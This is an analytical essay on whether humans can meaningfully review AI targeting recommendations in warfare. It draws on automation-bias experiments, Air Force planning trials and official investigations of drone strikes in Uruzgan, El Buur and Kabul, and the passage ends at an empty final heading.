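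Human Rights Watch's best answer to the argument that people also make mistakes without AI is scale. A tired analyst may misjudge one house, while a faulty system can repeat an error across thousands of records, and its users may not notice. Amnesty and its co-signatories add that AI has in practice made warfare more destructive, despite the promises of precision. Their claim is about casualties, so the speed of a campaign cannot prove it.

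### Control as a set of conditions

The ICRC agrees with the other two camps that people, not machines, must make the legal determinations. It points out that the law also requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, which well-designed software could help them do. But relying on one system's output alone to decide that an object is a lawful target would probably not satisfy the law. These are the ICRC's own observations in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which accompany a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

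According to the ICRC, human approval can become empty when decision-support software uses machine learning. Older software follows rules that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. Machine learning systems build their own rules from training data and can fail in ways that testers did not foresee, especially when an enemy uses camouflage or decoys. One program may also merge steps that people used to take separately, such as finding an object, identifying it and choosing a weapon, which leaves the person at the end to decide only whether to trust the system. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap, and its remedy is to give that person the means to disagree.

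Joseph Chapa, a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston, testified at the September hearing about how systems fail, how to audit them and how to train the people who use them. In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh, an analyst at a defence institute in New Delhi, proposes a test of whether such training has worked. The operator should be able to explain why the software recommended a target and what it cannot distinguish, such as a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel, but does not need to know the code. Manson's artillery targeter, who kept clicking "accept", would fail this test.

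Reviewers also need independent evidence. The ICRC suggests designing systems so that users can check an output against another source. A differently worded summary of the same target folder would not be independent evidence.

An audit trail would record what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed. Investigators could then trace a bad strike to an old database entry, a wrong label or a warning that somebody ignored. Supervisors could also spot an officer who had accepted 500 recommendations in a row. Somebody has to read these records. CSET recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation teams at its combatant commands, and those teams could do this work. Procurement offers another opportunity. Human Rights Watch cites Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who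 treat it as a point at which armed forces must secure commitments on responsible AI.

Workload is the hardest condition to define. The ICRC wants people to have enough time and space to deliberate, and it cites US Army guidance that recognises "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Singh asks for realistic time standards for legal review. Neither proposes a specific number of minutes per target or targets per shift, so a commander who wanted to follow a limit would not yet know what it is.

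Singh adds that the operator must be free to dismiss any recommendation, even one with a high confidence score. An armed force could test this and the other conditions in an exercise by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, then doubling the workload and counting again. The result would be better evidence of control than an officer's statement that a human was in the loop.

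Amnesty and its co-signatories reject this approach. They argue that no technical or procedural fix is currently adequate, and that proposing fixes helps make AI in military decisions seem normal. The ICRC concedes some of their case. It concludes from Holland Michel's report that a user may be willing to engage with the output but unable to, and that the obstacles grow as systems become more complex. The ICRC's best reply is that a reviewer can check a conclusion without understanding the model behind it. For example, an officer can notice children in the yard without knowing how the software scored the building. This reply is weaker when software has flagged a person because of phone contacts, since the reviewer may have nothing comparable to look at.

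Commanders are more likely to object that these conditions take time. CSET thinks AI can make military planning faster "while maintaining quality and human judgement", though this is a forecast from its case studies of ammunition supply and air planning, not a measured result. If it is right, some of the time saved could be used for checking. CSET also recommends putting the tools into command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Human Rights Watch would see that as more testing on the battlefield.

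The ICRC's conditions and those that Human Rights Watch sets for ending a moratorium share many elements, including time to deliberate and systems that users can understand. The ICRC urges caution and better design while use continues, whereas Human Rights Watch would halt the use of AI as a basis for targeting until states have shown that the conditions hold. Without a consequence such as a halt, an armed force could write the conditions into a manual, fail to meet them during a busy campaign and keep using the AI.

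### Where the views part

Some of these disputes are about facts that evidence could settle, and others are about principle:

- Can a reviewer recognise a wrong recommendation? Commanders rely on their staff to do so. Human Rights Watch expects automation bias and hidden errors to defeat them, while the ICRC thinks that training and a second source can make a difference.
- How much can someone see from a distance? Villar's kind of judgement requires details such as who lives in a house and what a man is doing there. If video and other sensors don't show these, extra minutes with the same images will add little.
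- Do people near the target help? A ground controller or local ally could supply the independent evidence that the ICRC wants. They could also add mistakes or motives of their own.
- At what volume does review stop working? Kurilla presents a capacity of more than 1,000 targets a day as an achievement. For Human Rights Watch, speed and scale beyond a user's mental capacity mean that control has gone.
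- Who is at fault when an approved strike is wrong? The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible. Singh objects that this can leave people liable for outcomes they could not realistically have predicted or prevented, and Amnesty's co-signatories want technology companies to consider their own culpability.
- Does AI reduce civilian harm overall? Greater accuracy may not be enough. If the average harm per strike halves but the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by 50%.
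- What does the law demand of the person who approves? Pentagon policy speaks of "appropriate" human judgement and Human Rights Watch of "meaningful" human control, and neither word tells an officer how much checking is enough. The wording may change. Emil Michael told senators on 19 May 2026 that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons needs updating, as The Cipher Brief reported in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. By mid-June a Senate committee had adopted an amendment requiring "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

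## Whether a reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation

Researchers can test whether people recognise a wrong recommendation by giving them some wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Few have tested military personnel this way. In the most relevant experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. That result supports the commanders, but the cadets made their own decisions before they saw the advice, whereas staff who use Maven start from the software's yellow box.

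### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst approves a box labelled "rocket launcher" around a truck full of drainpipes. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alert, as when the analyst overlooks a real launcher at the edge of the same image that the software did not box. Errors of omission can also kill civilians, since an officer who expects the software to warn of old data or people nearby may treat the lack of a warning as clearance to strike.

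The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Teaching reviewers only to distrust software could therefore also lead to deaths.

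People also miss things when they work without AI. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an example in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. When US forces tried Maven in Afghanistan, it picked out people whom human screeners had not seen.

### A worked example

Suppose software searches images of 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are military. It detects 90% of the military vehicles, so it flags 45 and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the other 9,950, which adds 199 false flags. Only 45 of the 244 flags, or 18%, are correct. As in the earlier launcher example, most flags are wrong because real targets are rare.

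A careful reviewer who checks each flag accepts 95% of the correct ones (about 43) and 20% of the false ones (about 40), so about 52% of the accepted flags are correct. A hurried reviewer accepts the same share of correct flags but 60% of the false ones (about 119), so only about 26% of the accepted flags are correct.

The effect of review is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of correct flags divided by the number of false ones. Before review, the odds are 45 to 199, or 0.23. Review multiplies the odds by the share of correct flags accepted divided by the share of false flags accepted. For the careful reviewer, this multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, which raises the odds to about 1.07. For the hurried reviewer, it is 1.58, which raises them to 0.36. A reviewer who accepts 95% of correct and false flags alike leaves the odds at 0.23, even though the log would contain 12 rejections.

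| Review | Correct flags accepted | False flags accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Accepts 95% of all flags | 43 | 189 | 18% |
| Hurried reviewer | 43 | 119 | 26% |
| Careful reviewer | 43 | 40 | 52% |
| Two careful reviewers, fully independent | 41 | 8 | 84% |

For nine in ten accepted flags to be correct, a single reviewer would have to accept at most about 5 of the 199 false ones. Later checks may catch some of the wrongly accepted flags before a strike, but no check on accepted flags will find the five military vehicles that the software missed.

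### Why a second look at the same evidence adds little

The careful reviewer's performance is hard to achieve. The software flagged the 199 civilian vehicles because they look military in the image, so they are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Some may be lorries carrying long loads under tarpaulins, and the reviewer has to tell these from covered launchers using the same pixels that led to the software's error. If the reviewer relies on the same features as the software, such as length and shape, they will accept correct and false flags at similar rates, and the review will add almost nothing.

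To do better, the reviewer needs information the software did not use. It may be in the image, such as a builder's name painted on the lorry, or come from elsewhere, such as video from an hour earlier that shows workmen loading pipes.

More accurate software can also make people worse at reviewing its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If developers halved the false flags in the example to about 100, but the reviewer came to trust the software more and accepted 40% of them instead of 20%, about 40 mistakes would get through, as before.

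Manson's artillery targeter, who went from scepticism to clicking "accept, accept, accept", may have been reassured in this way. GZERO Media does not report how many of the accepted targets were wrong. Accepting most of the flags would be reasonable if nearly all of them were right, but reckless if only 18% were. Either way, someone who accepts every flag without knowing the reason for it adds no information. Manson told Bateman that being told a human always decides is not enough. She wants to know how long that person had, and whether they would first doubt the machine or themselves.

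### The Patriot shootdowns and a nine-country experiment

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to the Patriot's automated tracking and to its identification system, which should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An automated decision aid made the first error, and people then failed too because established practice was to default to the automated settings.

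The Patriot crews worked in an organization that had already made it normal to accept the system's output. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from individual automation bias. If standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior commanders, and an operator who follows the procedures may not be biased. Experiments on people working alone cannot detect this failure.

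Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

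The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. The differences are modest, and the figures include all switches, even those from a wrong answer to a right one.

The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Among those who scored below 60% in practice, about half the switches by people with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to follow its advice, but adults who can barely identify aircraft shapes are a weak stand-in for trained imagery analysts.

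### What West Point cadets did with wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take the same test, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure errors of commission, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

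The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The AI was right in many of those rounds, so the rate at which people followed wrong advice is more useful. The researchers estimated this rate at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The two intervals do not overlap.

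Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that West Point's training helped but accept that they cannot prove it. Their model offers little direct support for this, since neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who followed wrong advice. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT and its rivals became familiar. The cadets may have been more careful because of their training, the kind of people West Point admits, or the three years between the two tests.

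The 8.3% is also lower than the share of wrong recommendations that would have passed a cadet's review, because it counts only cadets who began with the right answer and switched to the wrong one. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In practice rounds, cadets answered correctly 77% of the time. If that held in the test, they began with a wrong answer in about 23% of rounds, and roughly 31% of the AI's wrong recommendations would have ended as wrong decisions. The true figure was probably higher, because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds. A reviewer who let through 31% of the false flags in the vehicle example would produce a list that was about 41% correct.

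The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The figure for cadets is doubtful because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. Keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed isn't a rejection. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, so there should be about 519 such rounds with advice, and the researchers analysed 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

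The test could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not revise an answer without first receiving advice. The cadets also had no long shifts, no superior waiting for an answer and no lives at stake. They had 7 or 10 seconds for a first identification, less than the roughly 20 seconds reported for some approvals in Gaza, but they had all the information they needed in front of them. The reviewer in the earlier case of the walled compound, by contrast, has to find out who lives there now.

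### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on harder military problems in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The software wrote courses of action, meaning plans for which forces to send against a threat, by what route and with what weapons.

In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it was about 400 times faster, but that some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reported made-up output. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a human would have to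 stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were viable.

Each vendor produced about 300 solutions per problem, which is a lot to check. In one case the Air Force put the share of valid recommendations at 70%, and said a single adjustment would have raised it above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Nobody needs to read all 300, but someone has to make sure that the few that reach the commander are valid.

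The U.S. Air Force reported that in the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025, the best AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. These figures compare the best AI tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover the scenario, which involved several services. The gap is large, though a fairer comparison might narrow it.

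These results support the commanders' argument that people make mistakes without AI. But the scores measure how well each side wrote plans, so they do not show whether people can catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who writes a viable plan only half the time may still be good at spotting a bad one, just as many people can recognise a faulty proof they could not have written. A tactically valid plan can also send the right aircraft to the wrong building.

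### What might help reviewers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI in fields such as medicine, warns that reviewers can miss wrong outputs and also introduce errors. It says that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the reviewer's ability to identify them and on what the reviewer can do about them. Most proposed remedies try to improve the reviewer's ability to identify errors, although many targeting errors are hard to detect from the evidence on the screen.

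**Explanations** are the most popular proposal for helping reviewers spot errors. If the software highlights the long tubes that led it to flag a truck, the analyst at least knows what to question. But Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti (2025) suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users verify the output worked better. These findings come from general research on automation bias. The cadets received no explanations, so their experiment cannot show whether targeting staff would react the same way.

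**Confidence displays** have been tested at least indirectly in a military experiment. The researchers told participants either that the AI had undergone extensive testing or that its testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser, human or AI, was well tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as sensible calibration, and in real life it would be. In this experiment, however, the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. An untested confidence score beside a flag could likewise make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more accurate. Nobody in the experiment saw a separate score for each aircraft, so the effect of those scores on military reviewers is still unknown.

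**Forced delay** would make a reviewer wait a minimum time before approving a target. Neither aircraft experiment tested it. In the nine-country study, people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and a more obscured aircraft, so time alone may not explain the difference. Delay is most likely to help when the reviewer can use the time to open another source.

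In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each, without telling them how to use the time. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers ran workshops and did not measure how many errors each approach caught. In targeting, a reviewer who checked only borderline cases would not examine a compound that the database lists with high confidence as a rocket store, even if a family lived there.

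A second reviewer could do much more, if the two are independent. In the vehicle example, a second careful reviewer raises the share of correct flags from 52% to 84%. That calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a lorry the first misjudged than any other lorry. If both look at the same image, they will misjudge many of the same lorries. The second reviewer also should not know what the first decided. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so a colleague's approval can influence a reviewer as much as an AI's. The cadet study is the closest thing to a military test of this idea, but it tested advice from one analyst rather than a full second review.

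Asking reviewers to **commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation** would protect some of that independence. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, so the results cannot show how much difference it made. An analyst could do it for a few proposed buildings a day. It makes less sense for the first search through thousands of images, where the software is meant to save people from looking at them all.

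Planting false targets measures how many mistakes reviewers accept, and might also keep them alert. There appears to be no published military trial of this or of forced delay. Exercises are the safer place to try it, because in live operations a planted target could reach an aircrew if someone failed to remove it. Supervisors can also use the records they already have. Gaube and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI system's results over days or weeks as well as checking single outputs. A sudden fall in rejections across a command might mean that the software had improved or that reviewers had stopped checking, and investigators could recheck a sample of accepted targets to find out which.

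### An experiment that would settle it

The decisive experiment would test serving targeting staff, using their usual software, on old cases whose true answers are now known. The organizers would randomly assign the staff to four groups. The first would work without AI. The second would see the AI's recommendation and the evidence behind it. The third would also get an independent source, such as recent video or a report from someone near the target. The fourth would get the same material as the third but would record a judgement before seeing the AI's. The organizers would also score the AI alone, to find out whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

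The cases should include the errors that matter in real strikes. Some recommendations would contain a false detection, others a stale database entry or a summary that left out an analyst's doubts. Some images would contain a military vehicle or a group of civilians that the software had not flagged, so that the study finally measures errors of omission. Each group would review cases under light, normal and wartime workloads, including a full night shift, because reviewers who do well with ten cases may not do well with 200.

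For each group and workload, the organizers would count the false recommendations accepted, the correct ones rejected and the unflagged objects missed. They would need about 300 wrong recommendations in each condition to reliably detect a rise in false acceptances from 20% to 30%, and more in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A force that claims to process thousands of targets a day could easily run a test of this size.

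If the staff with AI caught most of the errors even at wartime workloads, the commanders would have the evidence they now lack. If only the groups with an independent source did well, the ICRC's conditions would become minimum requirements. If every group failed as the workload rose, Human Rights Watch would be right that human approval at that speed is not control, and the results would show roughly where the limit is. The organizers should promise in advance to publish the results, since commanders who have assured the public that humans decide would have little reason to release bad ones.

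## What an operator at a distance can see

A drone crew can watch a house for hours without danger to themselves. Supporters of remote strikes expect this to improve judgement, since the crew can wait for a clearer view or call off the attack. Truthdig's *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft* quotes President Obama's claim in May 2013 that conventional air power and missiles were far less precise than drones and likely to cause more civilian casualties.

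Critics answer that the crew see a small, silent picture and rely on other people to tell them what it means. In *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013), the geographer Derek Gregory suggests that the main problem may be interpreting the images, however sharp they are. Crews often describe themselves as 18 inches from the battle, the distance from eye to screen. Gregory thinks this makes them feel so close to the ground troops they protect that they see almost any Afghan near those troops as a threat.

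Official investigations of three American strikes in Afghanistan and Somalia help test these claims. In all three, cameras picked up a child before the attack.

### What reaches the screen

A camera can show a wide area or fine detail, but not both at once. If a video frame 1,280 pixels wide covers 1,280 metres of ground, each pixel spans a metre and a person is a single dot. If the operator zooms in until the frame covers 64 metres, each pixel spans 5 centimetres. An adult's shoulders then take up about ten pixels and a small child's about six, but a family 50 metres from the centre is outside the picture.

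*Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) lists poor awareness of the area around the target among the main causes of civilian harm from drone strikes in Afghanistan. Crews often used small weapons to limit damage, and these did not always destroy the target on the first strike. By the second strike, people might have run in to help the wounded.

The video also reaches the crew late because it travels by satellite, and the crew's commands take time to travel back. If the video is delayed by two seconds and the missile flies for 20, a child running at 3 metres a second can cover 66 metres between the moment shown on the screen and the impact. However, Lewis and Vavrichek do not list signal delay among the main causes, and it matters less when the target is a parked car.

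Roofs, walls and vehicles hide people for much longer, and aircraft run out of fuel. During the Uruzgan operation described below, a gunship commander warned at 05:31 that he could stay for at most five more minutes, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. When one aircraft replaces another, someone has to tell the new crew what the previous crew saw.

Much of this information passes through text chat. Video analysts type what they see into a chat room, and the drone crew or the strike cell reads it while watching the screen and talking on the radio. Chat keeps a written record and lets many people follow an operation, but messages reach only those with access to the room and can scroll out of sight before anyone acts on them.

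### Uruzgan, February 2010

*Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) recounts how three Chinook helicopters took off from a remote base in Uruzgan province at 02:45 on 21 February 2010. A US Special Forces team was going to search a village with Afghan soldiers and police. While waiting for daylight, the team received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. A Predator drone crew in Nevada then saw two vehicles driving towards the team and assumed they carried the attackers.

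Lewis and Vavrichek use the official investigation to reconstruct what followed. Video analysts in Florida watched the same footage as the drone crew and, unlike the crew, were trained to interpret it. Over three and a half hours, the analysts reported three possible weapons and two children, whom they also called adolescents. The crew told the Special Forces team about "teenagers", and later about "military-aged males". When the analysts said that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, the crew suggested that they might be moving around the team's flank. The crew also said the analysts had seen two weapons in a particular vehicle, which the analysts had never reported.

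The convoy changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team, but the crew still considered it hostile. When a pickup joined the two vehicles, the crew treated it as hostile too, and called this "guilt by association". When they heard that the analysts had seen a child, one crew member reasoned that a child helping a man of military age was also guilty.

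The analysts had doubts, but these did not reach the team intact. The drone crew left them out or changed them when speaking to the team, who could not see the chat. The team's headquarters in Kandahar could see the chat but did not correct the crew's account. The investigation blamed both the crew and the command posts, according to findings published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. It credited the ground commander with tactical patience for letting the situation develop over several hours. Waiting helped him little, because nearly everything he knew about the video came from the drone crew.

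The helicopter pilots who carried out the attack had heard about weapons and men but not children. They fired missiles at the vehicles and rockets at people on foot, then stopped when they saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. Being closer helped them recognise the mistake, but only after they had begun firing. The Associated Press's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* gives the toll as 23 civilians killed and 12 wounded.

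Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). An Air Force spokesman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the investigation had found problems with communication and decisions among both ground and air units. These criticisms are fair, but they do not explain why nobody waited. The team called for the strike in self-defence against an imminent threat, and US rules do not require such a threat to be immediate. The vehicles were still miles away, and the investigation found no urgent need to attack them.

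### El Buur, April 2018

On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike near El Buur in Somalia killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept (2023) obtained the Pentagon's investigation through a freedom of information request. Mother and daughter had accepted a lift in a pickup with several men. Staff in a US command room watched live video of the passengers getting in and logged them as adult males ("ADMs"), counting Luul and Mariam together as one man.

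The staff argued about whether four or five people were in the truck. After the strike, their most experienced analyst went through the footage many times and counted six. Somali officials say there were seven, which matches what Luul's brother found: four men dead in the truck, a young man beside it, and Luul and Mariam about 200 feet away.

The people in the room were therefore unsure how many passengers there were, but they lost sight of that doubt in the rush to attack. In the published account, nobody suggested before the attack that a woman or child might be aboard. But if trained staff can't agree on how many people are in a vehicle, they have good reason to doubt their record of those people's sex and age.

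The investigator called time the biggest factor in the mistake. The team felt pressure to strike as fast as possible, though the unredacted pages do not explain why. The most senior analyst on duty had eight years of experience with drone video, the youngest team member had six months, and the investigator wrote that some members had none. Todd Huntley, a former legal adviser to US special operations task forces, told The Intercept that inexperienced staff feel strong pressure to give the commander the answer they think the commander wants.

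After the first attack, the staff saw what the file calls a "survivor running away" and fired again, killing Luul as she carried Mariam. A former strike cell analyst who served in Somalia that year said a still image would have made it obvious that this was a woman with a child. The Pentagon redacted the images, so outsiders can't check that claim. Sarah Harrison, then a Pentagon lawyer, said policy still required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt, and asked why nobody reassessed the risk to civilians before the second attack.

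The investigator nevertheless concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement and that nothing in the procedures had caused the misidentification. If he was right, the procedures did not require anyone to establish who was in the truck before firing. He recommended that senior analysts remind their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed.

Somali sources told The Intercept that the driver and at least one other man belonged to al-Shabab, the armed group that controlled the area. The first label was therefore partly right, which may have made it easier to apply to everyone aboard. One passenger was a student who, a local official said, was travelling home for the school break.

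### Kabul, August 2021

In Kabul, the Americans had more aircraft overhead and more time. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing that his staff received more than 60 reports about further threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

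On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Up to six Reaper drones were watching the compound, and the strike cell followed the car for the next eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. He spent the day picking up his employer's laptop, driving colleagues and loading water containers to take home. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation that The New York Times obtained. Analysts judged a package in the car to be explosives because of its size and how carefully people handled it. They took the car's many stops as an attempt to avoid surveillance. One official believed that a man who shut the gate behind the car at the end of the day was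 probably part of the plot.

None of this was strong evidence. People also carry laptops carefully, and a driver with several colleagues to drop off makes several stops. An observation is evidence that a driver is an attacker only if it is more likely for an attacker than for someone running errands.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thought the intelligence had probably been sound and that staff had linked it to the wrong car and house. A rocket attack on the airport the next day supports his view. The attackers fired from a site about 200 metres from the original compound, and Times journalists identified their vehicle as a white Toyota.

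Several pieces of evidence could have stopped the strike:

- New intelligence suggested that the attack on the airport would not come until the following day, one official told investigators, but staff feared losing the car.
- A CIA drone was also watching, and its cameras showed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The released pages mention this drone but not what it saw, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to warn the strike cell.
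- The military's own video showed signs of a child at the house two minutes before launch. Said noted that finding them took careful study without the pressure of the moment.

The CIA operators had the clearest reason for doubt, but the published record does not show that it reached the military. Nobody recognised the evidence in the military's own video. The support teams operating the drones could send extra context to the strike cell only through secure chat, which Said listed among the communication failures.

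The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The youngest was two, according to Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*. Officials still held to their first belief after the strike, taking a large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car, though later analysis found that a propane tank was the most likely source. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead, but three days after the strike General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it "righteous".

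McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but he said at the same briefing that the urgency had left no time to study the pattern of life, meaning the ordinary routine of the people under observation. Both statements can be true, because the staff followed a suspect for eight hours but did not know his normal routine, so they had nothing to compare his movements with.

Said found no violation of the law and warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes that warning. The threat to the airport was unusual, but eleven years earlier the crew in the Uruzgan strike had also interpreted ambiguous movements in the countryside as signs of an attack.

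### Comparing drones with crewed aircraft

We can't tell from three bad strikes how often remote crews make such mistakes. The best-known comparison comes from Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Pentagon. Using classified data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011, he found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. The number of casualties per incident was about the same for both.

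Gregory asked how an "engagement" differed from an "incident", because supporters of drones could quote one result and critics the other. Lewis's later work on Pakistan counts each strike as an engagement and each strike that killed civilians as an incident. If he used similar definitions for Afghanistan, the two results are consistent. For example, crewed aircraft and drones might each have carried out 1,000 strikes, with crewed aircraft harming civilians in 5 of them and drones in 50. At four casualties per incident, crewed aircraft would have caused 20 casualties and drones 200.

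Lewis compared the two rates, reconstructed each strike that had caused civilian casualties and looked for common causes. The full study is classified, and the published summary omits the number of strikes or incidents behind the ratio. Drones accounted for only about 5% or 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan during that period, so the drone rate may depend on a small number of incidents.

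The missions may also have differed. If drones more often hunted individuals in villages while jets more often attacked fighters in open country, drone strikes would harm civilians more often even with equally good crews. The public summary does not show whether Lewis adjusted for this.

Gregory also points out that drones often find targets for other aircraft to attack. In Uruzgan, helicopters fired the missiles, so the attack would count as a crewed strike if strikes were classified by the aircraft that fired. Classifying such cases this way would make drones look safer than they were, and the true gap could be larger.

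The UK carried out over 300 drone strikes in Afghanistan and said it knew of civilian deaths in only one, which killed four farmers in March 2011, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes* (2014). The low count could reflect better training or stricter rules, but a government can count only the deaths it recognises. In July 2008, a US airstrike in Deh Bala, Afghanistan, hit a group walking to a wedding. A military spokesman denied any civilian deaths, and the government acknowledged them only after local people had found and identified the bodies.

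Lewis blames how forces used drones more than the drones themselves. Crews and analysts lacked training in judging patterns of life, telling civilians from fighters and waiting for a better view. Information also had to pass through more people, and in some cases someone knew a fact that would have stopped the attack if the others had known it.

The record in Pakistan gives his explanation some support. From the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures, Lewis calculates that 64% of US drone strikes there killed civilians before 2008, 34% in 2008 and 2009, and about 13% from 2010. The United States used drones throughout, so something besides remoteness must have changed. Changes in training may explain the decline, but changes in the choice of targets could also explain it. The figures also rely heavily on press reports. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*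 adds that Lewis should have given more weight to 2013, when civilian deaths in Pakistan fell close to zero.

The tenfold figure refutes the idea that drones are precise no matter who uses them, but it doesn't measure how much of the extra harm came from distance itself.

### When software supplies the first label

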